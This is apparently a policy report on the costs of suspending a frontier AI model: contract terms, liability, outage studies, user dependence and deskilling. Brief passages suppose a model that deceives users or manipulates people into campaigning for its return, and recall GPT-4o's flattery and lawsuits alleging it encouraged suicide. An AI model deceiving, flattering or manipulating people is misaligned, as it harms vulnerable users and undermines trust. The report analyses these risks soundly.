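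Manual procedures work only if people have practised them under realistic conditions. In London, Google's staff tried to switch the power over remotely, but the faulty controller blocked them. They then began connecting a standby supply by hand, but the batteries ran out before they finished. Google has since rewritten the emergency procedure, and Google Cloud reports that staff on site now practise it twice every shift. AWS is building tests for the lease-recovery process, for which it had no procedure in October 2025. Both companies had tested their equipment before these failures, but not in the state it was in when it failed.

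Some standard precautions against outages do little to help when a model is suspended. Cloud customers often run the same service in two regions so that one can take over if the other fails, but a suspended model is unavailable in both. Engineers usually fix a bad update by restoring the previous version, as Cloudflare did. That is safe when the fault is in a new file, but a suspended model's predecessor may have the same fault.

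Fallbacks that work for a day may also fail over a month. Hospital staff can write on paper for five hours and type up their notes afterwards. After three weeks, the backlog would be too large to clear in a few evenings, and the hospital would need a different way of working.

Organisations that ran Exchange Server on their own machines still had working email in November 2026 when customers of the cloud version did not. A firm can protect itself similarly by keeping an open-weight model on its own servers. It would have to pay for hardware that mostly sits idle and accept a weaker model, but no supplier or government order could switch that model off overnight. If the open-weight model itself turned out to be dangerous, the firm would have to notice the warning and shut the model down itself.

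## Contracts, service guarantees and liability

Most firms won't keep a spare model on their own servers. If their supplier suspends the model they use, any compensation depends on their contract, and standard contracts offer very little. OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard terms for business customers don't promise a particular level of availability, and they exclude liability for most of the losses an interruption would cause. Large customers can negotiate better terms, and OpenAI lets the order form a customer signs override its standard agreement, but outsiders rarely see these deals.

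### When a company may suspend a customer

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the company may suspend a customer's access if it reasonably believes that the service is at risk, that the customer is breaking the rules, or that the law prohibits supply. It may also suspend access if supplying the customer would become materially more expensive, or if a vendor cuts Anthropic off.

None of these grounds clearly covers a model that endangers the public. The terms mention "a risk to or attack on any of the Services", but a model that helps someone make a biological weapon threatens people, not the service. Anthropic could say that customers were misusing the model, but that would be untrue of nearly all of them.

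Anthropic's better argument is that it never promised customers Fable 5. It sells its services "as is" and "as available" and doesn't guarantee uninterrupted use, so a customer would struggle to show that withdrawing the model broke a promise. If one of the listed grounds for suspension does apply, the terms also rule out any liability for the consequences.

The May 2025 version of OpenAI's standard agreement permits suspension when the law requires it, when the customer breaks the rules, or in a "Security Emergency". It defines this emergency as use by that customer, or by the customer's own users, that could reasonably lead to a security risk or a credible risk of harm, among other things. This definition fits a customer running a hacking campaign better than it fits withdrawing a model from everyone because a few people have found a jailbreak. Withdrawing a model that deceived its users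 would be easier to justify under the definition, since any customer's use of it could cause harm.

OpenAI could instead treat the withdrawal as an update that "materially reduces" the service. It would then have to notify customers, who would have five business days to decide whether to leave. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, which tracks changes to the contract, shows that the January 2026 version kept this right to leave, along with the rules on refunds and damages.

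OpenAI's agreement for federal agencies, which the General Services Administration approved on 30 April 2026, gives the US government better terms by adding a refund and narrowing the grounds for suspension.

| | Anthropic, standard | OpenAI, standard | OpenAI, US federal agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension for legal reasons | Yes | Yes | Yes, for as long as reasonably necessary |
| Suspension for safety reasons | Risk to the service, or a customer breaking the rules | Security Emergency, or a customer breaking the rules | Security Emergency, for as long as reasonably necessary |
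| Notice of a suspension | Reasonable efforts | Reasonable efforts, or none if necessary | Reasonable efforts, or none if necessary |
| Promised availability | None | None | None |
| Refund or credit | None stated | Fees generally non-refundable | Pro rata refund if OpenAI discontinues a service |
| Cap on liability | Previous 12 months' fees | Previous 12 months' fees, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct | As in the standard terms, with a further exception for death or injury caused by negligence |

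Customers have even less protection for a model sold as a preview. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) disclaim any warranty that preview services will be available or uninterrupted, and the exit right doesn't apply to these services.

### Buying through a cloud platform

A firm that uses a model through a cloud company may have contracts with both the cloud company and the model's developer. In 2024, customers using Claude on Vertex AI, Google's platform for AI models, accepted separate terms with Anthropic (Anthropic, 2024). If Anthropic withdraws a model, the customer may have to work out which company, if either, promised to keep it available.

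Cloud companies often publish a service-level agreement, a contract term that promises a level of availability and sets the remedy if the company misses it. The remedy is usually a service credit, which is a discount on the bill. In OpenAI's *Service Credit Terms*, however, service credits are a balance that customers can spend on its services, and OpenAI can suspend that balance too.

Service-level agreements mainly cover breakdowns. They commonly exclude failures outside the provider's reasonable control, and many measure availability by counting server errors. In June 2026, Anthropic's API returned a "not found" error for requests to Fable 5, which normally means the request was wrong. A system that counted only server errors could therefore record full availability even though nobody could use the model.

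### Months of notice, or none

Companies usually warn customers well before they retire a model. In 2025, Anthropic promised in its documentation to give at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models, and Amazon promised Bedrock customers at least six months. A firm such as Verint can use that time to test replacements, but on 12 June 2026 customers had little more than an hour's notice at best.

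Anthropic's contracts normally require it to give a customer 30 days' notice before ending the contract, but it can end one immediately if it reasonably believes that the law prohibits it from providing the service. For a suspension, it promises only to make reasonable efforts to give written notice. A retirement schedule therefore shows how the company handles planned changes, but it doesn't guarantee any minimum warning in an emergency.

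The standard terms also set no limit on how long a suspension may last. Anthropic promises to resume service as soon as reasonably possible once the cause is "cured, where curable". A customer of either company can end the contract over a serious breach, but the company first has 30 days to fix it. The June suspension lasted about 19 days, so even if a customer had proved that it was a breach, Anthropic would have fixed it within the 30 days.

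Anthropic's standard terms let customers end the contract at any time. OpenAI's customers may have agreed to spend a minimum amount. If the contract ends, any unpaid part generally falls due at once unless the customer ended it "for cause", a phrase the agreement doesn't define. A customer that left because OpenAI had withdrawn a model might have to argue about whether it still owed the rest.

### What a customer would get for 19 days

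Suppose a retailer pays a fixed $30,000 for a 30-day month of access to a model and loses that access for 19 days. The model drafts replies to 1,000 customer emails a day. Without it, staff spend six more minutes on each email, which adds 100 hours of work a day. At $35 an hour, that costs $3,500 a day, or $66,500 over the 19 days.

| Terms | Payment to the retailer | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|
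| Anthropic, standard | $0 | 0% |
| OpenAI, standard | $0 | 0% |
| Assumed service-level agreement that credits 25% of the monthly bill | $7,500 | 11% |
| OpenAI's federal terms, if the retailer had them | $19,000 | 29% |

The $19,000 is 19/30 of the monthly fee. Even a federal agency might not get it, because the refund applies when OpenAI "discontinues" a service, and OpenAI could argue that it had only paused this one. Customers who pay for each request don't need this refund, since their bills fall as soon as they stop using the model.

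The cap on liability would be twelve months of fees, or $360,000, which is more than five times the retailer's loss. The bigger problem for the retailer would be that Anthropic also excludes categories of damage, including lost profits, "anticipated savings" and the cost of buying a substitute. The extra staff time is probably a lost saving, and a rival's model would be a substitute, so the retailer could recover nothing.

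### Does a safety suspension count as force majeure?

A force majeure clause excuses a company that can't meet its obligations because of events outside its control. Anthropic's standard clause is a single sentence covering "circumstances beyond its reasonable control". OpenAI's gives examples, including "governmental action", and ConductAtlas' *Provision record* (2026) shows that the clause was still in the contract in August. OpenAI's clause doesn't excuse payments, so a customer would still owe any fixed fee.

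A government order fits such a clause well because the company must obey it, but a voluntary suspension is harder to defend because the company chose it. The company could argue that it didn't control the outsiders who found the jailbreak, and that no responsible supplier would have kept the model running. But Anthropic has publicly predicted that someone will find universal jailbreaks, so a customer could answer that Anthropic should have prepared for one.

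Even the June order left room for dispute. It barred foreign nationals, so a customer with only American staff could argue that Anthropic had no legal duty to cut it off. Anthropic would reply that it couldn't check nationality in real time, and its terms protect it if it reasonably believed that supply was illegal. A customer might also blame the order on Anthropic's safeguards, though the company's later tests would help Anthropic answer that claim.

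The difference gives companies a reason to wait for an order before suspending a model. Anthropic refused a voluntary withdrawal in June and complied with a legal order hours later, though no public evidence shows that its contracts affected the decision. Its standard terms would have given it a good defence in either case. The incentive is stronger where a company has negotiated availability guarantees with large customers, because it might have to compensate them for a voluntary suspension.

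### Delta v. CrowdStrike

The CrowdStrike failure led to a dispute over how far a contract can protect a software supplier. According to ASIS International, Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, affecting roughly 1.3 million people, and claimed more than $500 million in out-of-pocket losses. Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court in October 2024.

The contract between CrowdStrike and Delta limits damages. 2LT reported that CrowdStrike's lawyer, Michael Carlinsky, expects the court either to find Delta's case weak or to cap damages at a few million dollars. If the limit were $5 million, Delta could recover about 1% of its claimed losses.

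Delta accuses CrowdStrike of gross negligence, which in Georgia means failing to take even slight care. Courts are often less willing to let a contract shield a company from liability for gross negligence than for an ordinary mistake. In May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe ruled that Delta could try to prove this claim, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025).

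The judge relied on Delta's allegation that CrowdStrike would have found the fault by testing the update on a single computer. She also noted that CrowdStrike's president had publicly said the company did something "horribly wrong". But she didn't find that CrowdStrike had been grossly negligent. AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage* quotes her as applying the "indulgent standards" of an early ruling, in which a court takes the plaintiff's account as true.

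Press reports disagreed about who had won. Reuters emphasised that Delta could pursue much of its lawsuit, including a claim of computer trespass, while Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* listed fraud, product liability and deceptive business practices among the claims the judge threw out. But Delta had already withdrawn the product liability and deceptive practices claims, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*, and the judge rejected only part of the fraud claim. Transportation Today also read the ruling as a sign that the contract would limit any damages, so even if Delta proved gross negligence, it might recover only a small part of its loss.

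According to CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*, the two sides were still gathering evidence when the company filed its annual report in March 2026. No court had yet decided in the case whether CrowdStrike was grossly negligent.

#### What the case means for a suspended model

Delta alleges that the release was careless. A company that records its evidence, tests its shutdown command and then withdraws a dangerous model would be in a much better legal position. It would be more exposed to liability if it ran an untested command that took down all its models, or if it ignored strong evidence of danger and kept the model running.

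OpenAI's liability cap has an explicit exception for gross negligence. Anthropic's doesn't, but its terms apply only as far as the law allows. California law governs Anthropic's contracts with customers outside Europe, and California courts have been reluctant to enforce advance waivers of liability for gross negligence.

Customers may never get a public ruling like Delta's, because both companies require private arbitration for most disputes and bar class actions. OpenAI's terms group similar claims into batches of up to 50, each with one arbitrator, if at least 25 customers with the same or similar lawyers file them within 90 days. Batching could settle many claims quickly, but other customers would learn little about their own legal position from the results.

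A business can also owe its customers money that it can't recover from its supplier. A federal court dismissed airline passengers' claims against CrowdStrike in June 2025, and their appeal was pending in March 2026. In January 2026, however, a judge allowed passengers suing Delta to revive some of their claims (Caulder, 2026, *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit*). A travel agency whose AI model was suspended partway through handling bookings could face similar claims, and would have little prospect of recovering the money from the AI company.

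Replacing the model in a hurry can cause further legal trouble, because a firm may have promised clients that it would keep their data with a named supplier or test any new system before using it. Greenberg Traurig advises firms to check such promises before they reroute work, and to record when access stopped and which model they used instead. It also warns that a vendor might keep sending requests to a suspended model unless the customer steps in.

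### Payments and duties that continue

An AI company still has to pay for computing power while its model is offline. In October 2025, OpenAI contracted to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's Azure cloud services, TelecomTalk reported. If spread evenly over ten years, those purchases would cost about $68 million a day.

Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month under their agreement, so 19 days would cost about $790 million, and the 90 days needed to cancel would cost about $3.75 billion. If Anthropic withdrew all its models, it would earn nothing from customers on this computing capacity during that time, though it could use some of the machines for research or to repair the models.

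The company would struggle to avoid these bills by calling its own decision force majeure. Contracts often exclude payments from that defence, as OpenAI's customer contract does for customers' payments. Clauses that let a company delay purchases or resell unused computing power during a safety suspension would help more.

Customers who reserve capacity in advance can have the same problem on a smaller scale, because they pay for it whether they use it or not. They keep most of the reservation's value if they can move it to an older model, but if the contract ties it to the suspended model, they pay for capacity they can't use.

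Government contracts can restrict a developer's decision to suspend a model. OpenAI's federal terms prevent any "material reduction in Services" for an agency without an authorised official's consent, and require OpenAI to keep performing during a dispute. They allow suspension in a Security Emergency, but that clause focuses on the customer's use. If OpenAI discovered a hidden fault in a model, an agency that depended on the model could argue that OpenAI needed permission to withdraw it.

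#### What companies tell investors

AI companies also have to describe such risks to investors. Anthropic warned in its October filing that its safety positions could bring political backlash. The government had already forced it to withdraw two models in June, so presenting a forced withdrawal as hypothetical could have misled investors. A warning based on the June withdrawal would also make it harder for shareholders to claim that a later suspension had surprised them.

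CrowdStrike's experience suggests that shareholders don't automatically win such cases. Investors accused it of making misleading statements before the 2024 failure, but a judge dismissed their suit in January 2026 and they didn't appeal. The company still recorded about $178 million in expenses related to the failure over two financial years, after insurance. Its settlement offers to certain customers were too small to affect its accounts.

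### Banks must plan their exit

If a bank in the European Union uses a model for important work, its contract with the supplier must include commitments about availability. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers banks, insurers and other financial firms. When a technology supplier supports a critical or important function, the contract must include precise performance targets, and the firm must have a documented exit plan that it tests and reviews.

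A model that screens payments for fraud probably supports a critical function, while one that helps staff word their emails probably doesn't. For the fraud-screening model, the bank has to identify an alternative and work out how to move its data and operations without disrupting its customers.

DORA also requires these contracts to provide for a transition period, during which the supplier continues the service while the bank moves. That works when a contract ends normally, but a company that has just found a model dangerous shouldn't keep it running for six more months. It could offer an older model for the transition, provided that model doesn't have the same fault. It might, so a bank's plan should also cover losing all of a supplier's models overnight. For fraud screening, that might mean switching to simpler software and having staff check the largest payments by hand.

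### Terms that would make a suspension easier

A clearer contract could protect a company that suspends a model in good faith without making its customers bear all the losses. It could give customers something in return for each protection the company gets.

| What the AI company needs | What customers could ask for |
|---|---|
| A right to withdraw a model from everyone if it reasonably believes the model poses a severe danger | Written reasons within a few days, and a review by an independent expert |
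| Permission to act without notice | Updates at fixed times, and access to a fallback model they have already tested |
| Protection from claims for lost business | An automatic pro rata refund and a pause in minimum payments |
| Freedom to keep the model offline until it is safe | A right to leave without penalty after, say, 14 days |

The protection should depend on the company having real evidence of danger. Otherwise it could cite safety to drop a model that had become too expensive to run. Anthropic's current terms allow it to suspend service over a material increase in costs, and they provide for this more clearly than for suspension over danger to the public.

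Refunds would make suspensions more expensive for the company, which might discourage it from ordering one. But a pro rata refund covers only the service the customer didn't receive, which in the retailer's case would be $19,000 of a $66,500 loss. Full compensation would be a much stronger deterrent, because one decision could make the company liable for the losses of thousands of customers.

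## Effects on workers, patients and other users

Any refund for a suspension goes to the firm that signed the contract. The firm's employees, customers or patients may lose more than the firm does, and most have no agreement with the AI company.

Researchers have measured some of these losses by studying times when a model became unavailable without warning. People who choose to give up AI may differ from those who keep using it, but a ban or an outage cuts off everyone at once. Researchers can compare the affected users with similar people elsewhere, or with the same users on an ordinary day.

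### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and the service returned at the end of the month after OpenAI responded to those concerns. Economists used public records from GitHub, where programmers store and share code, to compare programmers in Italy with those in nearby countries. They subtracted the change in the other countries from the change in Italy to remove the effect of anything common to all of them, such as the approach of Easter.

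*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported a fall in software releases by Italian GitHub users in the first two working days of Italy's ChatGPT ban. A release is a finished version that others can download, and the study counted only users who listed an employer or other organisation. About 2.4% of these users published a release on a given day, and the ban lowered that by 1.2 percentage points, or around 50%. The margin of error runs from roughly a 10% fall to a 90% fall. Total activity didn't change, and the drop in releases had disappeared after two days.

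The same economists replaced that paper a year later with a larger analysis, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). In *Beyond Code* (2025), Bonabi, Bana and colleagues followed programmers for much longer and reached different conclusions.

| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | Over 8,000 | Over 36,000 | 88,022 |
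| Comparison countries | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Time covered after the ban began | Five working days | Four working days | The four-week ban and four weeks afterwards |
| Overall effect | Fewer releases for two days, among users with an affiliation | No significant change in output, but fewer issues closed | 6.4% less output during the ban |
| Less experienced programmers | No clear difference | About 10% more likely to be active for two days | 15.2% less output |

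The two later studies disagree most about beginners. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners did better without ChatGPT because it often gave them faulty code whose errors they couldn't easily spot, though they accept that it may just have distracted them. Bonabi and colleagues found that the newest quarter of users lost the most and hadn't fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT came back. Their longer study period can't fully explain the disagreement, because overall output in their data was already down 7.9% in the first week. The studies also used different comparison countries and defined beginners differently, so the effect on beginners remains uncertain.

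The loss did not fade steadily. Bonabi and colleagues could not distinguish Italian output from normal in the second and third weeks of the ban, but in the fourth week it was down 7.4%. The statistical evidence for that drop was weaker. Programmers also took up fewer new programming languages during the ban.

Neither study could identify which programmers had been using ChatGPT, so the average is hard to interpret. If only a quarter had, a 6.4% average fall overall would mean an average fall of about 26% among users. Both studies also relied on public projects, many run by volunteers, so they provide little evidence about paid work on private code.

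#### Ways round the ban

Many Italians looked for ways around the ban. On its first working day, searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on Google's 100-point scale. Kreitmeir and Raschky also found that about 9% more Italians used hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals a user's location. They thought time spent on these workarounds might explain the brief drop in releases.

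Programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, which ran on OpenAI technology. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that the rival chatbots Claude and Google's Bard were accessible, but Bonabi and colleagues say neither launched in Europe until after the period they studied.

Users could get round Italy's ban with a VPN, but a VPN wouldn't restore access to a model that its developer had withdrawn worldwide, so the Italian results may understate the effect of a global suspension. They may also overstate it, because users now have many more models to switch to. The ban is a closer guide to the effect of a European Commission order, which would cover only the EU, so determined users could still use a VPN.

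### Investors and analysts

The Italian ban also seemed to move share prices. In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that Italian firms with more exposure to generative AI underperformed less exposed firms by about 9% during the ban. According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, the gap was about 1.5% over three days and 5.48% over the 20 trading days around the ban.

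That fall is too large to be explained by one month without a chatbot. If a firm is worth 15 years of its current profits, losing an entire month's profit should lower its value by one part in 180, or about 0.6%. Investors must have feared lasting restrictions on AI in Italy, or something else must have hurt the same firms in the same weeks.

The evidence on financial analysts is easier to interpret because it compares Italian and foreign analysts who covered the same company. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Italians issued fewer earnings forecasts during the ban. The drop was larger among those whose earlier reports looked as if AI had helped write them. Forecasts also became less accurate, and the gap between the prices at which investors could buy and sell shares widened.

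Short outages show how quickly such effects can start. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) examined US share trading during eight ChatGPT outages that occurred in trading hours between February and August 2023 and lasted from 18 minutes to four hours. Trading volume was roughly 10% below average, according to Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market*, an article from the researchers' university. The decline did not begin until about 30 minutes into an outage, which suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to digest information and not to place orders. The decline was larger for companies that had just published news and for those whose owners included many fast-trading institutions.

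*GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) used a later and larger sample of 21 full outages in 2023 and 2024, and found that small investors' trading volume fell by 5.6% and their number of trades by 6.3%. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* found that share prices also took longer to reflect new information during outages.

None of these researchers could see who was using ChatGPT or why. An investor who trades two hours late may lose nothing, so a 10% fall in trading volume doesn't mean investors lost 10%. The outages are good evidence that professionals had come to rely on the chatbot within months of its release, but they are a poor measure of what that reliance was worth.

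### Work without AI in 2026

Most of these figures come from a time when chatbots were new and much less capable. Newer claims are more dramatic but less well supported. After Claude was down for part of 24 February 2026, NDTV's *Brief Claude AI Outage Led To "90% Productivity Drop In Silicon Valley"* reported a startup founder's claim that productivity there had dropped 90%, a figure nobody had measured.

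There is better evidence that programmers now dislike working without AI. When METR (2026) tried to repeat an experiment on how much AI speeds up software developers, significantly more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off some developers. The refusals made the results unreliable, because the developers who gain most from AI were probably the most likely to decline.

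In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues asked frequent users in South Korea to go without language models for four working days and keep a diary. The analysis included ten participants, six of them students. They put off some tasks until the study ended and abandoned others. One stopped polishing emails to her professor, and another worked overtime because finding teaching materials took much longer than she expected.

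Some of the effects were welcome. Participants felt they understood their work better and that it was more their own, and two found that colleagues gave more useful help than a chatbot. But these were volunteers who knew when the four days would start and end and could plan around them, whereas users couldn't opt out of a real suspension. One participant said she wouldn't have joined if she had had a coding assignment due, because she had never done one without ChatGPT.

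### Do people lose the skills they need?

A firm may plan for staff to do the work themselves while a model is offline. That plan fails if those staff have become worse at the work than people who never had AI.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, some participants solved 12 fraction problems with help from GPT-5 and others worked without it. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Those who had used AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%.

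The comparison had a flaw. To remove people who couldn't do fractions, the researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but a weak participant with AI could pass by copying its answers. They excluded 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, counting those who failed an attention check. A second experiment fixed this by testing everyone beforehand without help. The gap in scores shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 (71% versus 77%), and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

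How people used the assistant seemed to matter. In the second experiment, those who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who had no AI. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Participants also earned nothing extra for correct answers, and the test came minutes after the assistant was removed, so Liu and colleagues may have measured annoyance as well as lost ability.

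Another randomised experiment, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), found no such harm. Participants worked on a problem with or without AI, then answered questions about it unaided. Those who had used AI did no worse, and the less educated among them did modestly better. But they could draw on what the AI had told them about that problem, whereas Liu's participants faced new problems.

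The evidence from schools is just as divided. PPC Land (2026) reports that Stromberg, Lei and Wu followed 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils for 30 months and found that generative AI raised homework scores by 18% but lowered closed-book exam scores by 20%. *Little Impact of ChatGPT Availability on High School Student Test Score Performance* (Huntington-Klein, 2026) identified areas of the United States where pupils used ChatGPT heavily by how much its use fell in the summer holidays, and found no meaningful effect on average test scores. An area-wide average could hide large losses among the heaviest users, especially if other pupils gained.

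#### Doctors who lose an AI assistant

The best clinical evidence comes from colonoscopy, where many doctors have used software that highlights possible growths on the screen. In a Polish study, doctors working without the software found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before their clinics adopted it and in 22.4% afterwards. That would mean about one more patient in 17 leaving with an undetected adenoma. But the study compared two periods, and patients or workloads may have changed between them. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) treats the result as a warning sign that doesn't establish how large or lasting the effect is.

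A Norwegian trial didn't find the same decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 examinations by 13 doctors before, during and after they used such software. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
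|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change from the first period to the last in either group, but the trial was too small to rule one out. For the less experienced doctors, the results were consistent with anything from a fall to about 27% to a rise to about 39%, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period.

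These studies suggest that staff may do somewhat worse in their first days without AI than colleagues who never used it, especially if they had let it do the work for them. The studies don't show that people forget how to do their jobs. The bigger risk may be new staff who never learned to do the job without AI, but no study of a sudden withdrawal has followed them yet.

### When users demand a model back

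Some people miss a particular model even when a more capable one replaces it. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, the default model until then, from ChatGPT without notice. About 700 million people used the chatbot each week. Most accepted the change, but a vocal minority protested online that they had lost a companion or creative partner whose warmth GPT-5 lacked. A day later Sam Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, and it returned within days.

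OpenAI tried again in 2026, announcing on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. If that means 0.1% of the 900 million people who used ChatGPT weekly at the time, about 900,000 people were affected. Users protested again, but this time OpenAI removed the model as planned.

A safety suspension would look more like OpenAI's first attempt to withdraw GPT-4o, in August 2025, with no notice and everyone affected at once. OpenAI could restore the model when users protested because it had withdrawn it for convenience, and bringing it back put nobody in danger. A company that suspends a model for safety would face similar pressure and would need to resist it, possibly for weeks and possibly without being able to publish its evidence. It would help to state at the start what has to happen before the model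 can return, so that users don't think protesting will speed it up.

Users' affection is also a poor guide to whether a model is safe, because a model that manipulates people might inspire the strongest campaign for its return. In April 2025 OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o because it flattered people too much, and several families have since sued the company, alleging that the model encouraged a relative's suicide.

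Some of the people who lose access to the model will be vulnerable. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The two groups may overlap. At today's 1.2 billion weekly users, each would be about 1.8 million people. Nobody knows whether losing the chatbot would make them safer or less safe. Crisis lines and doctors can help, but some of these people may have turned to a chatbot because they couldn't face a person or couldn't get an appointment. An app can still display a crisis line's number without its model, and that page should not depend on any AI.

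### Where lives or basic services could depend on a model

Public evidence of dependence on frontier models is much thinner than the range of possible uses suggests.

| Service | Evidence of dependence | What could take over |
|---|---|---|
| Military | Strong: the Pentagon needed about three months to move two-thirds of its AI work off Claude | Other companies' models, after testing |
| Security teams | Moderate: more than 100 US organisations and agencies got Mythos 5 back before the public got Fable 5 | Older models and ordinary scanning tools |
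| Hospitals | Strong for specialised image software, weak for frontier models | Staff, working more slowly |
| Emergency call lines | Mostly supposition | Human call-takers, if enough are on shift |
| Benefit offices | Mostly supposition | Caseworkers, with a growing backlog |

Suspending a frontier model wouldn't normally affect the hospital AI software with the best-supported benefits, which is built for one task and isn't a general-purpose chatbot. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women in which AI support raised the number of breast cancers found at screening from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the work of reading scans by 44%. A clinic that lost this software and returned to the old method would have about 79% more reading to do.

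The evidence that doctors depend on chatbots is weaker. In a randomised trial that Sánchez also covers, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the doctors were making poor use of it. Withdrawing it would have made almost no difference to their diagnostic reasoning. That may no longer hold for newer models or for doctors who have learned to work with them.

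Hospitals also use language models to draft notes and replies to patients. Staff can write these themselves, as they did on paper during the CrowdStrike failure, but that leaves them less time for patient care. Patients are more likely to suffer from this loss of staff time than from losing a chatbot that was their only source of a diagnosis.

A benefit office could be slower to recover. Suppose it receives 1,000 claims a day and uses a model to check the documents. Without the model, its staff can process only 700. A suspension as long as the one in June would last about 12 working days and leave 3,600 claims waiting. If the office can handle 1,200 a day once the model returns, clearing the backlog would take another 18 working days. Somebody who needs the money for rent could be in serious trouble well before then.

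People who can't switch models themselves have the fewest alternatives. A claimant can't choose which model the benefit office uses, and soldiers on a classified network can use only the models approved and installed there. Disabled people may rely on a product built around one model. In 2023, for example, the app Be My Eyes introduced an assistant that used GPT-4 to describe photos to blind users. The app can also connect them with sighted volunteers, who are a good fallback for reading a label but less so for a private letter.

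Services could find out how much they depend on a model by listing the tasks that would stop without it and how long each can wait. A hospital might be able to delay discharge letters for a day but interpreting for patients for only a few minutes. The most urgent tasks need a human or a tested second model on hand, regardless of the contract's terms.

### Attackers lose the model too

Suspending a model with strong hacking skills takes it away from criminals and from the people defending against them. In June, Anthropic's Glasswing partners, who used Mythos 5 to find and fix flaws in their own software, lost access to it for at least two weeks.

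Whether attackers or defenders lose more from a suspension depends partly on what each has already found. An attacker who used the model to discover a flaw still knows about it after the switch-off, while a defender who knows about the same flaw has to write a fix, test it and install it everywhere without the model. If a team has 200 flaws to fix and can fix 40 a week with the model but 10 without it, the work takes 20 weeks instead of five.

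A suspension would interrupt longer hacking campaigns that use the model, unless other models can do nearly the same work. If they can, criminals can switch at once, while a bank or a hospital may need weeks to approve a replacement.

A company can give defenders an advantage over attackers by restoring the model to vetted defenders first, as the US government allowed with Mythos 5. This makes sense when the danger is misuse by outsiders. But if the model might deceive its users, defenders should be among the last to regain access, because they would be letting it into the systems they most need to protect.

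## What a suspension would cost

Anyone deciding whether to suspend a model has to weigh the losses to users against the danger, which is easier with even a rough total in money. Most of the inputs are uncertain, so the calculation should be simple enough for a reader to change a number and redo it:

Cost = Σ (v × u × d) + S + R

The symbol Σ means a sum over groups of users. For each group, v is the value its members get from the model each day beyond what they pay, u is the share of that value that no fallback replaces, and d is the number of days. S is the one-off cost of switching. R is the provider's lost revenue, leaving out money that other companies collect instead.

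### Counting each payment once

Suppose a firm pays $100 a day for a model that does $300 worth of work, for a net benefit of $200. If the model is suspended and nothing replaces it, the firm loses $200 a day and the provider loses $100, for a total of $300. Anyone who put the firm's loss at $300 and then added the provider's lost revenue would count the same $100 twice.

If the firm moves to an equally good rival, the provider still loses $100 a day, but the rival gains it. Society loses only the effort spent on switching. If the firm has already paid for the month and gets no refund, it bears the whole $300 and the total stays the same. Subscriptions, which customers usually pay for in advance, made up 21% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and usage charges made up the other 79%, according to Sacra.

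All this assumes that the provider's costs don't fall while its model is offline. That is roughly true of Anthropic, because some of its contracts require it to pay for computing power even if it uses less (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026).

An estimate of lost revenue can also count the cloud platforms' commissions twice. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* points out that Anthropic reports gross revenue, which includes the cloud companies' share of what customers pay. Anthropic's lost revenue would therefore already include Amazon's lost commission.

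### How much customers spend

Anthropic's sales were running at about $81 billion a year at the end of October 2026, or $222 million a day. The company extrapolates the annual figure from 28 days of usage charges and one month of subscriptions. *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026) reports recorded revenue of $17 billion for July to September, or $184 million a day. Growth since the summer probably explains most of the difference.

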